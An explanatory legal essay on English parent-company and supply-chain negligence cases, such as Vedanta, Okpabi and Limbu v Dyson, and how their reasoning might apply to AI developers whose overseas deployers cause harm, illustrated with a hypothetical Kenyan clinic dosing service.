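# Parent-company liability cases and AI developers' responsibility for overseas deployers

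## How one company comes to be sued for another's harm abroad

Parent-company liability is the legal responsibility that a company (the parent) may bear for harm arising from the business of another company it owns (the subsidiary). In the lawsuits that have shaped the subject, the two are in different countries. The business might be a copper mine in Zambia or a dam in Brazil, while the parent has its head office or stock-market listing in London. Such suits began in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly in the United States and England, according to *Achieving Access to Justice in a Business and Human Rights Context*. In England the claimants relied on ordinary tort law, which lets people claim compensation from a wrongdoer with whom they have no contract.

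Lawyers have since tried to apply the same reasoning to companies that own no part of the business that caused the harm and only bought from it or sold to it. This makes the cases relevant to artificial intelligence. A company that trains an AI model and sells access to it abroad seldom owns its customers, but it may set the rules they work under, monitor how they use the model and be able to cut off their access. Whether it is liable to someone injured by a customer's service is an open question, and for now any answer based on the parent-company cases is an argument by analogy.

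### Why claimants look past the local company

In law, a company is a person separate from its shareholders. It holds its own property, owes its own debts and answers for its own wrongs, and its shareholders ordinarily risk only what they invested. English courts apply the same rule when the shareholder is another company. In 1990, in a case about the asbestos group Cape, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a corporate group as a single enterprise. A parent is therefore not normally liable for its subsidiaries' debts or legal breaches, as Ahmed explains in *The Evolution of Business and Human Rights Litigation against Multinational Companies*.

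Being able to sue the parent company matters most to an injured person when the local company cannot pay. The best-known English example is the claim that Lord Briggs (2019) allowed to go forward in *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others*. Some 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had repeatedly discharged toxic matter into the streams that were their only source of water. The mine belonged to Konkola Copper Mines, a Zambian company. Konkola employed about 16,000 people, but there was some evidence that it might prove insolvent, and the trial judge accepted that this was a genuine reason for the villagers to want a judgment against its London parent as well. That parent, Vedanta Resources, claimed to have only 19 employees of its own, eight of them directors, in a group with some 82,000.

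Claimants sue the parent partly because it is solvent, but also because this can give them access to the English courts when they could not pay for a case of this size at home. Clifford Chance's *Risk without borders* (2026) puts the British litigation-funding market, in which investors finance lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, at an estimated £3 billion, and identifies it as a main reason such claims are increasing.

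### What the claimant has to prove

Claimants get round separate personality by accusing the parent of its own negligence, rather than asking the court to make it pay for the subsidiary's fault. Lord Briggs endorsed an earlier judge's explanation that the legal principles are the same as for any outsider, such as a consultant who had advised the subsidiary. A company with no shares in the wrongdoer can therefore face the same kind of claim. Ahmed doubts that the basis of liability matters much to a parent that loses, because paying for its own negligence leaves it about as badly off as if the court had ignored its separate personality.

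The claim is nearly always in negligence, and to win, the claimant must establish four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm that person or a class of people to which they belong. The defendant must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable company in its position would. The breach must have caused the harm, which a judge usually tests by asking whether the harm would have happened without the breach. The loss must also be of a kind that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

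In general, nobody is liable in negligence for a third party's wrong, though there are exceptions. In a claim against a parent company or a supplier, the third party is the company that ran the mine or factory, so the parties mostly argue about whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.

To decide whether a duty of care exists, English judges first look for a relationship that earlier decisions have recognised, such as that between doctor and patient. Where none fits, they reason from the closest analogies and ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough (proximity), and whether it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. No precedent has recognised a duty between the maker of a general-purpose AI model and its customers' customers, so a claimant would have to start from the nearest decided cases, which include the parent-company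 decisions.

### Rulings that a claim may go ahead

Most of the famous English decisions came before any trial. The companies argued that the case did not belong in England, partly on the ground that the claim against the English parent was hopeless and served only to bring the foreign subsidiary into an English court. The judge then had to decide whether the claim against the parent raised a "real issue to be tried".

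The threshold is low. It is in substance the test for summary judgment, which lets a court dispose of a claim without a trial because it has no real prospect of success. The judge applies the test very early, usually with little more than the claimant's written case and before disclosure, when each side must hand over its relevant documents. This timing matters in a claim against a parent, because the proof of what head office did is in its own files. Lord Briggs thought it "blindingly obvious" that the villagers' case would depend heavily on internal papers they had not yet seen. A claimant may not simply hope that something will turn up, but a judge must not ignore reasonable grounds for thinking that a fuller investigation would change the evidence.

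Judges have found it hard to keep these hearings short. The papers in the Vedanta appeal ran to 8,945 pages and 142 legal authorities, though Lord Briggs thought the appeal raised only one difficult point of law. The villagers issued their claim in July 2015, and the Supreme Court did not settle that it could proceed until April 2019. In Okpabi, two claims by Nigerian communities against Shell over oil pollution, the lower courts threw out the case against the parent. The Supreme Court reversed them in 2021 because they had conducted what Macfarlanes' *Mass tort litigation in England for overseas environmental harm* calls a "mini-trial" on the evidence, when the only question was whether the claim was arguable.

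A company that loses at this stage has not been found negligent, because no judge has yet decided the disputed facts. Still, Ahmed observes that these rulings, although formally about jurisdiction, have shaped the law on when a parent is liable. They are good authority on which kinds of conduct can create a duty, but only a trial could show how much of that conduct is enough.

These cases rarely reach trial, so courts seldom decide the question of fault. *Corporate Human Rights Litigation* (Hearon, Zorob and Regalia, 2020) reviewed 200 lawsuits against companies around the world and found that 54% had begun in a different country from the alleged abuse, and that many of these had spent years on jurisdiction alone. The review gives no settlement rate, but the six group claims discussed in Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta* give a rough idea of how such cases end. Two have settled,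 one failed because the claimants sued too late, two had not reached trial when Ashurst wrote, and one has produced a judgment on liability. Six cases are too few for a percentage.

Vedanta, one of the two cases that settled, did so in 2021. The other is Limbu v Dyson, in which 24 migrant workers from Nepal and Bangladesh alleged forced labour at Malaysian factories that supplied the appliance maker. The English courts accepted the case and ruled in January 2026 that Dyson could face more than a hundred further claims. The parties then settled, with a trial set for April 2027. Dyson denies liability. Mishcon de Reya's *Responsibility without liability* (2026) suggests that mounting costs, the risk of an unwelcome precedent and the company's reputation all contributed to the settlement. The campaign group Mind the Gap accepts in *Settling cases* that settlements can bring real benefits to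 victims, but objects that they stop the law from developing.

The case that did reach judgment concerns the Fundão dam in Brazil, which collapsed in 2015. Its operator, Samarco, was a joint venture between the mining companies BHP and Vale. In November 2025 the High Court in London found BHP liable to more than 600,000 claimants, in a claim worth about £36 billion. Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable* (2025) describes this as the first time a court has held a UK-domiciled parent liable for the actions of an overseas subsidiary. The judge applied Brazilian law, however. In *Município de Mariana v BHP*, Mrs Justice O'Farrell (2026) listed as her first key finding that BHP was strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, as a "polluter" under Brazil's environmental statute. She also found BHP at fault under the Brazilian Civil Code. Her judgment shows in detail how a court weighs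 a parent's involvement after seeing the documents, but it does not settle what an English duty of care requires.

The case is ongoing. Insurance Journal's *BHP Refused Permission to Appeal UK Judgment Over 2015 Brazil Dam Collapse* (2026) reports that the High Court refused BHP permission to appeal in January 2026, and that the company said it would ask the Court of Appeal directly. According to Rose's *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal* (2026), by November the Court of Appeal had agreed to hear a separate dispute over who controls the claimants' side of the litigation.

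### The AI supply chain

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to many uses. The developer trains the model on text, images or records from data suppliers, then provides it to others. A host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs the model on its computers. An application builder fits the model into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, and users ask it questions. Often the same business, called the deployer, builds the product and runs it for the public.

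This division of roles, with an added category for people who are affected by the product but never use it, is close to the one in the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The page introducing *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, lists a team of six who drafted the statement. The statement does not bind any court, but judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

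Contracts govern most dealings between adjacent companies in the supply chain, such as developer and deployer, and set warranties, limits of liability and who bears which risk. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that contract will remain the main way of allocating losses from such harms. But an injured member of the public usually has no contract with the developer, and may have none with the deployer. Strict product liability, which makes a producer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, is also of little help. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI inside physical goods such as robots but probably does not reach pure software. An injured user's main claim against the developer is therefore in negligence.

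The taskforce's barristers think that on that route a developer will usually escape liability for uses of a general-purpose model that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested sufficiently. They see more risk for the maker of a narrow application, who knows its intended use. The distinction depends mostly on foreseeability, so a developer's position can change once it learns what a particular customer is doing.

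How a developer releases a model affects how much it can learn about the model's use and what it can do about misuse. With hosted access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the deployer sends it requests over the internet, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). Whoever runs those computers can record the requests, look for forbidden uses and close the account. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's files, including its weights, the numbers produced by training that the model's behaviour depends on. Anyone who downloads the files can run and retrain the model on their own machines. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot see a breach on somebody else's computer or shut the model off.

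### The clinic example

Suppose an English developer sells hosted access to its model to a Kenyan company with which it shares no owners. The Kenyan company, as deployer, runs a text-message service that advises clinic patients on medicines. The developer's usage policy forbids advice on doses unless a clinician checks it first, and its terms of service allow it to monitor the deployer's use and suspend access. The developer receives two complaints about the service's dosing advice and does nothing. Six weeks after the complaints, the service tells a patient to take a wrong dose, which injures her.

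The patient has an obvious claim against the Kenyan company, and the facts leave room for argument on every element of a claim against the developer. On duty, she has had no dealings with the developer, but its own policy shows that it had this danger in mind. Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would do after two complaints about one customer among perhaps thousands. On causation, she would argue that a suspension in those six weeks would have kept the wrong dose from reaching her, and the developer could reply that the Kenyan company would have switched to a rival's model and sent out the same advice. Whittaker notes that a court need not require proof that the harm would not otherwise have happened, and may instead ask whether the defendant materially contributed to it. The complaints make it hard for the developer to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but it could still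 argue that the Kenyan company used the model for a purpose the company had failed to test.

No court has decided a case against an AI developer over harm caused by an overseas deployer. Whittaker writes that very few AI liability disputes of any kind have reached the courts, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* makes the same point in its title.

Three variants change one fact each. In the subsidiary variant, the English developer owns the Kenyan company, which brings the example closest to the mining and oil cases. In the open-weights variant, the Kenyan company has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers. The developer may still receive complaints, but it cannot check them against any records or suspend the service. It can only issue a warning or improve the next version. In the American variant, the developer is based in the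 United States, so the patient can no longer count on suing it in England as a local company, and American rules on liability for wrongs abroad become relevant.

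## When a parent company owes a duty for its subsidiary

A company does not owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms merely because it owns the shares. English judges have repeated this in every leading case, including the ones the parent lost. Since 2012 they have been working out what else a parent must know or do to owe that duty, mainly in four cases about asbestos, election violence, copper mining and oil pollution. Only the asbestos case reached trial. A Dutch appeal court has also ruled against a parent, on a narrow point.

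### Asbestos at Uxbridge

David Chandler loaded bricks at a works in Uxbridge for a total of about eighteen months between 1959 and 1962. His employer, Cape Building Products, also made asbestos board there in an open-sided factory, and the dust drifted to where he worked. About fifty years later he developed asbestosis. By then his employer no longer existed, and its insurance policy had excluded the disease. He sued the parent company, Cape plc, and won at trial. The Court of Appeal dismissed Cape plc's appeal in *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), where Lady Justice Arden described the case as one of the first in which an employee had established at trial that his employer's parent was liable.

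Cape had done much more than hold shares in the subsidiary. It had run the asbestos business at Uxbridge before selling it to the subsidiary in 1956, and the subsidiary kept the same working practices. Cape's board approved the larger spending. Its chief chemist looked for ways to suppress dust, and one of its doctors was researching the link between asbestos and lung disease. In 1961 that doctor visited Uxbridge to discuss a worker with asbestosis, then wrote on Cape's notepaper to the government's factory inspector about the rules. The subsidiary had its own works doctor and safety committee, and the Court of Appeal accepted that Cape was not responsible for carrying out safety measures there. But the danger came from the design of the factory, which Cape had set up and knew to be unsafe.

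Arden started from a recognised exception to the rule that nobody is liable for a third party's wrong: a person may have to prevent the harm if a relationship makes them responsible. Lawyers call this an "assumption of responsibility". She thought "attachment" might be more accurate, since a court can find such a responsibility even if the company never volunteered for it. She then described circumstances in which a parent may be responsible for the health and safety of its subsidiary's employees:

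1. The two businesses are the same in a relevant respect.
2. The parent knows more than the subsidiary, or should, about a health and safety matter that is relevant to their industry.
3. The parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe.
4. The parent knows, or ought to foresee, that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on it to use its superior knowledge for their protection.

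A parent's habit of intervening in production or funding may be enough to prove the expected reliance, even if it did not usually intervene in health and safety. Cape had argued that the court should ignore the normal features of being a parent company, such as approving capital spending or sharing directors with the subsidiary. Arden refused, because groups organise themselves in so many ways that no one can say what is normal for all of them. She concluded that Cape should either have advised the subsidiary on the steps needed to protect its workers or have made sure that it took them.

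### Election violence in Kenya

The next important claim failed, although the parent's documents seemed to help the claimants. Violence after Kenya's presidential election of December 2007 killed 1,333 people nationwide. Armed mobs invaded a Rift Valley tea plantation where about 100,000 workers and relatives lived, and attacked people from rival tribes. The 218 claimants, seven of them the estates of murder victims, sued the local operator, Unilever Tea Kenya, and its English parent, alleging that they lacked adequate crisis plans.

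The High Court judge rejected the claim because she thought neither company could have foreseen that the violence would reach the plantation. She added that a duty of this kind would make Unilever a surrogate police force. In *AAA v Unilever plc* (2018), the Court of Appeal left those points to the Kenyan courts and dismissed the appeal because the parent's connection with the victims was too slight. To establish a close enough connection, the claimants had to show that Unilever had substantially taken over management of the Kenyan company or had advised it on how to manage the specific risk. They conceded that Unilever had not taken over management, and the court found no sign of relevant advice.

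Unilever's mandatory group policies required its operating companies to have crisis procedures, and managers had to confirm each year, up the chain to the chief executive, that they had reviewed their risks. But the Kenyan company trained its own staff and had written its own crisis plan in August 2007. The plan covered ethnic clashes and civil unrest around elections, including the possible evacuation of a targeted group. Unilever was by then almost entirely a consumer goods business, and the Court of Appeal accepted that it knew no more about Kenyan politics than the plantation's managers did. Cape, by contrast, had known more than its subsidiary about the hazard in its case.

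### Zambian copper

By the time the Zambian villagers' claim reached the Supreme Court in 2019, *Unilever* could be read as limiting a parent's duty to cases where it had taken over the subsidiary's management of the relevant activity or advised it on the relevant risk. Vedanta's lawyers argued for an even firmer limit, under which a parent could never incur a duty merely by setting group-wide policies and expecting local managers to follow them.

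Lord Briggs rejected that limit at paragraph 52 of his judgment. He pointed out that group guidelines on a dangerous activity such as mining might contain systemic errors, and that a subsidiary following them as a matter of course might then injure people. He agreed with Sales's summary of the law in *Unilever* but was reluctant to "shoehorn" every case into two categories, since a parent may be anything from a passive investor to the manager of the whole group as if it were a single business. LexBlog reports that the court also rejected treating *Chandler*'s four indicators as a limit.

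At paragraph 49, Lord Briggs explained when a parent owes a duty of care. Leigh Day's *Lungowe & Others v Vedanta and KCM* (2019), a briefing by the villagers' solicitors, quotes the passage at length. A majority shareholding may enable a parent to take control of its subsidiary's operations, but the parent has no duty to do so, to the subsidiary or to anyone else. The shareholding proves only that the parent had the opportunity. Whether the parent owes a duty of care depends on how far, and in what way, it used that opportunity in the relevant operations, by running them itself or by supervising or advising the people who did.

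The word "relevant" limits the rule considerably. A parent might decide its subsidiary's dividends, borrowing and senior appointments but leave waste treatment entirely to local engineers. Someone whose water the waste had polluted could not rely on the parent's financial control alone, although under *Chandler* that control might help to prove that the subsidiary would expect guidance from the parent.

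The villagers had evidence closer to the activity that they blamed for their injuries. Vedanta had published statements taking responsibility for environmental standards across the group and for monitoring and enforcing them. It also told the public that it had the same ultimate control over the mining company as if it owned the whole, although the Zambian government held a significant minority stake, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019). Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing risk in multinationals* describes a management services agreement that required Vedanta to provide the mine's owner with services including employee training. Lord Briggs thought that the published statements alone made it well arguable that Vedanta had intervened sufficiently in the running of the mine.

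That ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead. Zambian law determined how much a parent must intervene before it owes a duty, and how much Vedanta had intervened was a question of fact for trial. By the end of the proceedings, the number of claimants had grown from 1,826 to more than 2,500, over 600 of them children, according to the case summary *Lungowe v Vedanta*. The companies settled in 2021 before any trial, so no judge decided whether Vedanta owed any of the claimants a duty.

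### Nigerian oil and the four routes

The claims against Shell tested the same rule on a larger group. One came from the Ogale community of about 40,000 people in Rivers State, Nigeria, and the other from 2,335 people in the nearby Bille kingdom. The claimants blamed repeated oil spills on a Nigerian subsidiary, the Shell Petroleum Development Company, which operated the pipelines for a joint venture. The subsidiary held 30% of the venture, and Nigeria's state oil company held 55%.

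After *Vedanta*, the claimants reorganised their argument around four ways Royal Dutch Shell, then the group's parent, might have come to owe them a duty. Lord Hamblen listed these at paragraph 26 of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* (2021). He accepted them as convenient headings but warned that they were not special tests for parent companies.

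Route one applies when the parent takes over the management of the relevant activity or shares it with the subsidiary. Shell's internal rules offered some support for this, since a business division answering to the parent generally approved a decision before the subsidiary formally took it. A former employee in the subsidiary's security department went further, saying that the subsidiary's managing director had "effectively a puppet role" and that an executive of the parent made all the key safety and environmental decisions. Shell disputed this, maintaining that the subsidiary made its own operational decisions and knew more about Nigerian oil operations than the parent did.

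At paragraphs 146 and 147, Lord Hamblen criticised the lower court for focusing too much on control, which he called "just a starting point". He observed that every parent in a sense controls its subsidiaries, so proof of control does little to establish a duty. The question is whether the parent actually managed part of the work. For example, a subsidiary might be legally in charge of a pipeline while people sent by the parent decide when to inspect it.

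Route two applies when the parent gives defective advice, or issues a defective group policy, that the subsidiary carries out as a matter of course. Suppose a group manual requires every mine to check its waste ponds once a year, when sound practice is once a month. Local managers follow it and miss a leak all winter. The parent may be liable for the mistake in the manual even if none of its staff ever visited the mine. The UK Supreme Court made no ruling on this route, though Lord Hamblen noted that the claimants had not yet identified any systemic errors in Shell's standards.

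Route three covers a parent that issues policies and also takes active steps to see that its subsidiaries follow them, such as training, supervision and enforcement. Sheehan (2019), in *Developments in Parent Company Liability*, explains that a parent can be liable for failing to implement and enforce a sound policy that it designed, as well as for a flawed one. Shell is again an example. Its safety manual, according to the claimants, included more than 170 engineering practices with mandatory safety requirements, and the heads of its business divisions confirmed each year how far their operations complied with the group's rules. If more than 1,000 litres of oil spilled in a sensitive area, someone had to tell a member of the parent's executive committee within 24 hours.

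Route four is holding out, in which the parent tells the public that it supervises and controls its subsidiary, whether or not it does.

The UK Supreme Court decided that the claim was arguable on routes one and three, and left the other two open. Most of its criticism of the lower courts concerned evidence. The claimants had obtained only two of the internal documents they relied on. A former employee supplied one during the Court of Appeal proceedings, and Shell produced the other on the last day of the hearing there because the judges had ordered it to. Without the appeal, the claim would have failed before any judge had seen either document. The litigation has continued, with High Court rulings in 2025 and 2026.

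### The Dutch ruling on leak detection

On 29 January 2021, two weeks before the judgment in *Okpabi*, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that Shell's parent company itself owed Nigerian villagers a duty of care concerning leak detection on the Oruma pipeline. Nigerian farmers and the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie had sued Shell in the Netherlands over leaks from pipelines in the Niger Delta. The court applied Nigerian law, which draws heavily on English decisions. It held the Nigerian subsidiary liable for the damage from two of the spills, near the villages of Oruma and Goi, and ordered both companies to ensure that the Oruma pipeline had a leak detection system.

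The Dutch judges had a kind of evidence that the English claimants lacked. They had earlier ordered Shell to hand over its annual compliance letters, its audits of pipeline condition and emergency response, and the plans for correcting the faults those audits had found. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Hamblen cited the documents covered by this order as the most obvious examples of those likely to matter in the English claims.

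The finding against the parent concerned only one safety measure on one pipeline, and the subsidiary was liable for the two spills. This fits what Arden had written in the Court of Appeal nine years earlier, that a parent's responsibility need not match its subsidiary's and might extend only to high-level advice or strategy. A claimant therefore has to identify the particular thing the parent should have done and connect that failure to the injury.

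### Is the test too open?

Whether a parent company owes a duty depends on the facts of each case, so a company might reasonably complain that it cannot plan around the rule. Its lawyers can give examples of policies, audits and reporting lines that could make it liable for a subsidiary's accidents, but they cannot give it a clear boundary, because the Supreme Court has rejected the boundaries that companies proposed. Ashurst, which advises companies on how to reduce the risk of "inadvertent" liability, assumes that a parent can take on a duty without meaning to.

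The Shell case lends this complaint some weight. Three judges in the lower courts thought the claim against the parent hopeless, while Sales, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, and four Supreme Court justices thought it fit for trial on largely the same material. The UK Supreme Court recounts that one of the three, Lord Justice Simon, worried that a duty based on standards Shell applied in every country might extend to an unlimited number of people. Sales replied that the parent of a large group should not escape a duty that the parent of a single subsidiary would owe on identical facts. That seems right, since the claimants would still have to prove what the parent did about the pipelines in their case. Five months later Sales rejected the claim against Unilever, where the parent had left the relevant decisions to its Kenyan subsidiary.

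The legal reply to the complaint is that this is ordinary negligence law, which is always open in this way. Lord Briggs held that the principles for deciding whether one person owes a duty for another's harmful activities "are not novel at all" in these cases. *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) identifies this passage as the answer to Vedanta. An engineer who advises a mine, or an inspector who certifies its dam, has no exhaustive list of duties either. Both work out what they owe from what they have taken on and what they know.

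The shortage of trials is a greater difficulty for companies. They can consult many decided cases on an engineer's duty, but on a parent company's duty they have only *Chandler*, the Dutch ruling and the BHP judgment under Brazilian law. Companies cannot determine from these how many audits amount to supervision.

A parent that supervises less to avoid liability also takes a risk, although *Unilever* gives that approach some support. Cape lost because it knew of a danger and failed to advise, and under route two a parent can be liable for a bad manual without supervising anyone.

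### The clinic example with a parent and subsidiary

If the English developer in the clinic example owned the Kenyan company, the injured patient would still be arguing by analogy, and a judge might have to decide under Kenyan law whether the developer owed a duty. Owning the shares would not itself establish one. As owner, the developer could have replaced the subsidiary's directors or closed the service, but under paragraph 49 of *Vedanta* that power is only an opportunity to intervene.

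The four *Chandler* indicators fit her claim fairly well. Both companies depend on the behaviour of the same model, although only the subsidiary advises patients. The developer probably knows far more about how the model goes wrong, for example by presenting a false figure as certain. The two complaints gave the developer reason to think the service was unsafe. A small company with no model engineers would naturally rely on its parent for that knowledge. Chandler was an employee and she is a member of the public, but the villagers in Zambia and Nigeria were also members of the public, and the Supreme Court let their claims proceed.

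The developer would rely on *Unilever*. Its policy required a clinician to check any advice on doses, and it could say that it left the rest to the subsidiary. The developer's position would be close to Unilever's if the Kenyan managers wrote their own clinical procedures, trained their own staff and only confirmed once a year that they had done so. It could add that the subsidiary knew more about Kenyan clinics and prescribing. That argument is good if the mistake concerned local practice, but much weaker if the model would have made the same mistake anywhere.

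Under the four routes, how the companies work together would matter more than ownership. If the developer's engineers wrote the instructions that steer the model in the medicine service, or approved each new version before its release, the patient could argue that the two companies managed the service jointly. The requirement for a clinician's check looks sound, so under route two she would need to find an error elsewhere, such as a group template that gave subsidiaries a wrong list of questions the model could answer unchecked.

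Route three would depend on how the developer used its right to monitor. If its staff regularly read samples of the dosing advice, told the subsidiary what to correct and checked that it had done so, they were supervising the activity that injured her, and six weeks of inaction after two complaints would be strong evidence of breach. If nobody ever looked at the records, that right was another unused opportunity. If the staff never supervised the service, she would have to fall back on *Chandler* and argue that the developer knew enough about the danger to owe her a duty to act. To find out what happened, she would need the developer's review logs and its messages to the subsidiary, and she would have neither at the start of the case.

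## Control by contract over suppliers and deployers

A developer rarely owns the businesses that deploy its model, so the parent-company cases help an injured user only if their reasoning extends to companies linked by contract. *Vedanta* gives some reason to think it does, because Lord Briggs treated a shareholding as only an opportunity to intervene, and a contract can also create that opportunity. Claimants have made this argument against companies that buy from foreign factories in two cases, an English one that settled before trial and an Ontario one that failed.

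### The workers at Dyson's suppliers

The 24 workers who sued Dyson had made parts for its appliances at two factories in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. ATA Industrial and a sister company, Jabco, ran the factories under a contract between their parent and Dyson's Malaysian company. The workers alleged that recruiters had trapped them in debt, that managers had taken their passports and made them work beyond their 12-hour shifts, and that police had assaulted one man after he tried to expose the conditions. They sued Dyson's Malaysian company and two English Dyson companies, but not their employers.

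In *Dhan Kumar Limbu & Ors v Dyson Technology Limited & Ors* (2024), the Court of Appeal summarised the workers' argument that Dyson owed them a duty of care. The argument began with four documents that the English companies had issued for the supply chain: an ethical code of conduct, a modern slavery statement, a policy on recruiting migrant workers and a standard for workers' accommodation. The code banned forced labour and the withholding of identity papers, and the workers said they had suffered both. They alleged that Dyson had implemented these rules through training, regular audits and enforcement, and had employed staff in England to do so.

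They also alleged that Dyson knew about the abuse, because public sources described a high risk of forced labour in Malaysian manufacturing, Dyson's own audits must have revealed the abuse, and Andy Hall, a British specialist in migrant workers' rights, had written to the company about ATA from August 2019. Dyson ended the contract in November 2021. Its solicitors later explained that it had found some of Hall's complaints justified.

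The lawyers argued that these facts fit three of the four routes in *Okpabi*: defective policies, policies that a parent actively enforces, and holding out. They also argued that these routes could cover a supply-chain contractor as well as a subsidiary. They alleged that Dyson breached its duty because its policies contained systemic errors that made them ineffective, and because it failed to enforce them. They relied on much the same conduct to argue that Dyson was jointly liable for false imprisonment and assault at the factories.

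Dyson denied knowing of the alleged abuse or taking on any responsibility for the workers. It mainly argued that the workers wanted to make it pay for the acts of independent companies that it neither owned nor controlled.

No judge has ruled on that answer. The 2024 appeal concerned only whether the case should go ahead in England, and Dyson accepted for that purpose that the claims had a real prospect of success. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than *Okpabi*, in which the Supreme Court heard argument on the point and decided that the claim was arguable.

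Mr Justice Pepperall then had to plan the trial in *Dhan Kumar Limbu & Ors v Dyson Technology Limited & Ors* (2026). Dyson wanted the court to decide first whether it had owed and breached a duty, assuming that the workers' account of the factories was true. The judge agreed that Dyson's control and auditing of the factories, and its knowledge of how the workers were living, might well be the central issues. But he did not see how a court could decide what Dyson knew about conditions that the court was only assuming to exist. He ordered a single trial of liability for a sample of the workers, probably six, and accepted that it could be ready by 15 April 2027. He declined to plan around claims that another 70 to 100 workers were considering but had not yet issued.

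He also ordered Dyson to hand over some documents early, because the workers knew the conditions at first hand but not what head office had learned about them. The documents included minutes of at least four meetings with ATA, the reports of six audits, six letters to ATA from Dyson's chief legal officer, and documents covering Dyson's requests and approvals for ATA's staff to work on their rest days. If the rest-day documents showed that Dyson had helped to decide when people worked, the claim would have rested on Dyson's part in running the factory as well as on a code of conduct.

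The case settled before trial, so nobody outside it has learned what the documents would have proved. Leigh Day's *Dhan Kumar Limbu and others v Dyson Technology Limited* (2026) announced the settlement, in which Dyson admitted no liability, six weeks after the order. The notice gave the expense of litigation and the benefits of settling as the reasons. The two sides had budgeted a combined £12.7 million for claims that Pepperall thought were each likely to be fairly modest in value.

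After the 2024 appeal, A&O Shearman's *English courts take jurisdiction over Malaysian forced labour allegations* noted that no English authority established that a company could owe a duty for its supplier's acts. The settlement left the question undecided. A judgment would have applied Malaysian law, though the Court of Appeal thought it differed only slightly from English law on the points in dispute.

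### The collapse of Rana Plaza

The Canadian claim arose from the April 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed garment factories. The collapse killed 1,130 people and injured 2,520. One of the factories belonged to New Wave, which sewed clothes for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) describes Loblaw's supplier code, which required a safe and healthy workplace and compliance with local law. Loblaw hired an inspection company, Bureau Veritas, to check compliance. Bureau Veritas's audits in 2011 and 2012 reported 30 breaches of the code at New Wave, including a failure to produce a business licence. Loblaw did not follow up on any of them. It had bought a basic audit that did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

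The survivors and families claimed $2 billion in *Das v George Weston Limited*, named after one of the Loblaw companies. They argued that a company that sets safety standards and sends auditors takes on some responsibility for safety. In 2017 Justice Perell of the Ontario Superior Court dismissed the claim without a trial, holding it "plain and obvious" that it would fail. He applied the law of Bangladesh, whose one-year time limit barred the claims of everyone except those who had been minors when the building fell. Bangladeshi courts had never decided such a case, and the expert witnesses agreed that those courts would look to English law. Much of the judgment is therefore Perell's view of English negligence law.

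Perell held that Loblaw had no control over the factory or its dangers. He also thought that the workers had not relied on Loblaw, because many could not read, knew nothing of its standards and would have come to work anyway. He saw policy reasons for and against imposing a duty of care. It would hold Canadian companies to account when they profited from a reputation for responsibility. But companies would also learn that adopting a code of conduct attracts lawsuits, and the duty would risk a "massive extension of liability", as the Canadian law firm Siskinds quotes him.

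The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the court distinguished the English parent-company cases because Loblaw had little control over the factories, was not in the same business, knew no more than they did about structural safety and had never undertaken to audit the building's structure. These are largely the indicators from *Chandler*, and Loblaw did not meet them. The court accepted that Loblaw and Bureau Veritas might owe duties to people outside their contracts, but only within the limits of what each had undertaken to do.

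Pitel (2018), in *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*, found it disquieting that the court had to predict Bangladeshi law from experts' arguments about Indian and English cases. The appeal also ended four months before the Supreme Court decided *Vedanta* and more than two years before *Okpabi*, so the Ontario courts could not consider either decision. In both, English judges refused to rule out a new kind of claim at an early stage. An English judge today would probably be less certain than Perell that such a case was bound to fail. But the facts would still count heavily against the workers, because Loblaw had no special knowledge of the building and had never undertaken to check it.

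Doorey objects that Loblaw's defence contradicted its own supplier programme. A code makes sense only if the buyer can make suppliers obey it, by threatening to cancel orders or promising more, yet Loblaw denied in court that it had any such influence. Justice Perell praised the programme even though Loblaw had ignored 30 breaches of it. This is a good argument against Perell's policy reasons, but it does less to show that Loblaw ever used its influence over the safety of the building, which a claimant would have to prove under *Vedanta*.

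Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff (2017), who were Bureau Veritas's lawyers, suggest in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* that if Loblaw's policy had mentioned the structure of its suppliers' factories, Perell might have found the relationship close enough for a duty of care. Dyson's rules did cover the abuses its suppliers' workers complained of, and Hall had reported mistreatment at ATA to the company, so the Dyson claim was stronger than *Das* on this point.

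### Testing the analogy with a developer

To extend these cases to a model developer, an injured user has to show that the contract gave the developer an opportunity to intervene in the deployer's work, that the developer did intervene, that it knew more than the deployer about the hazard, and that the deployer relied on that knowledge.

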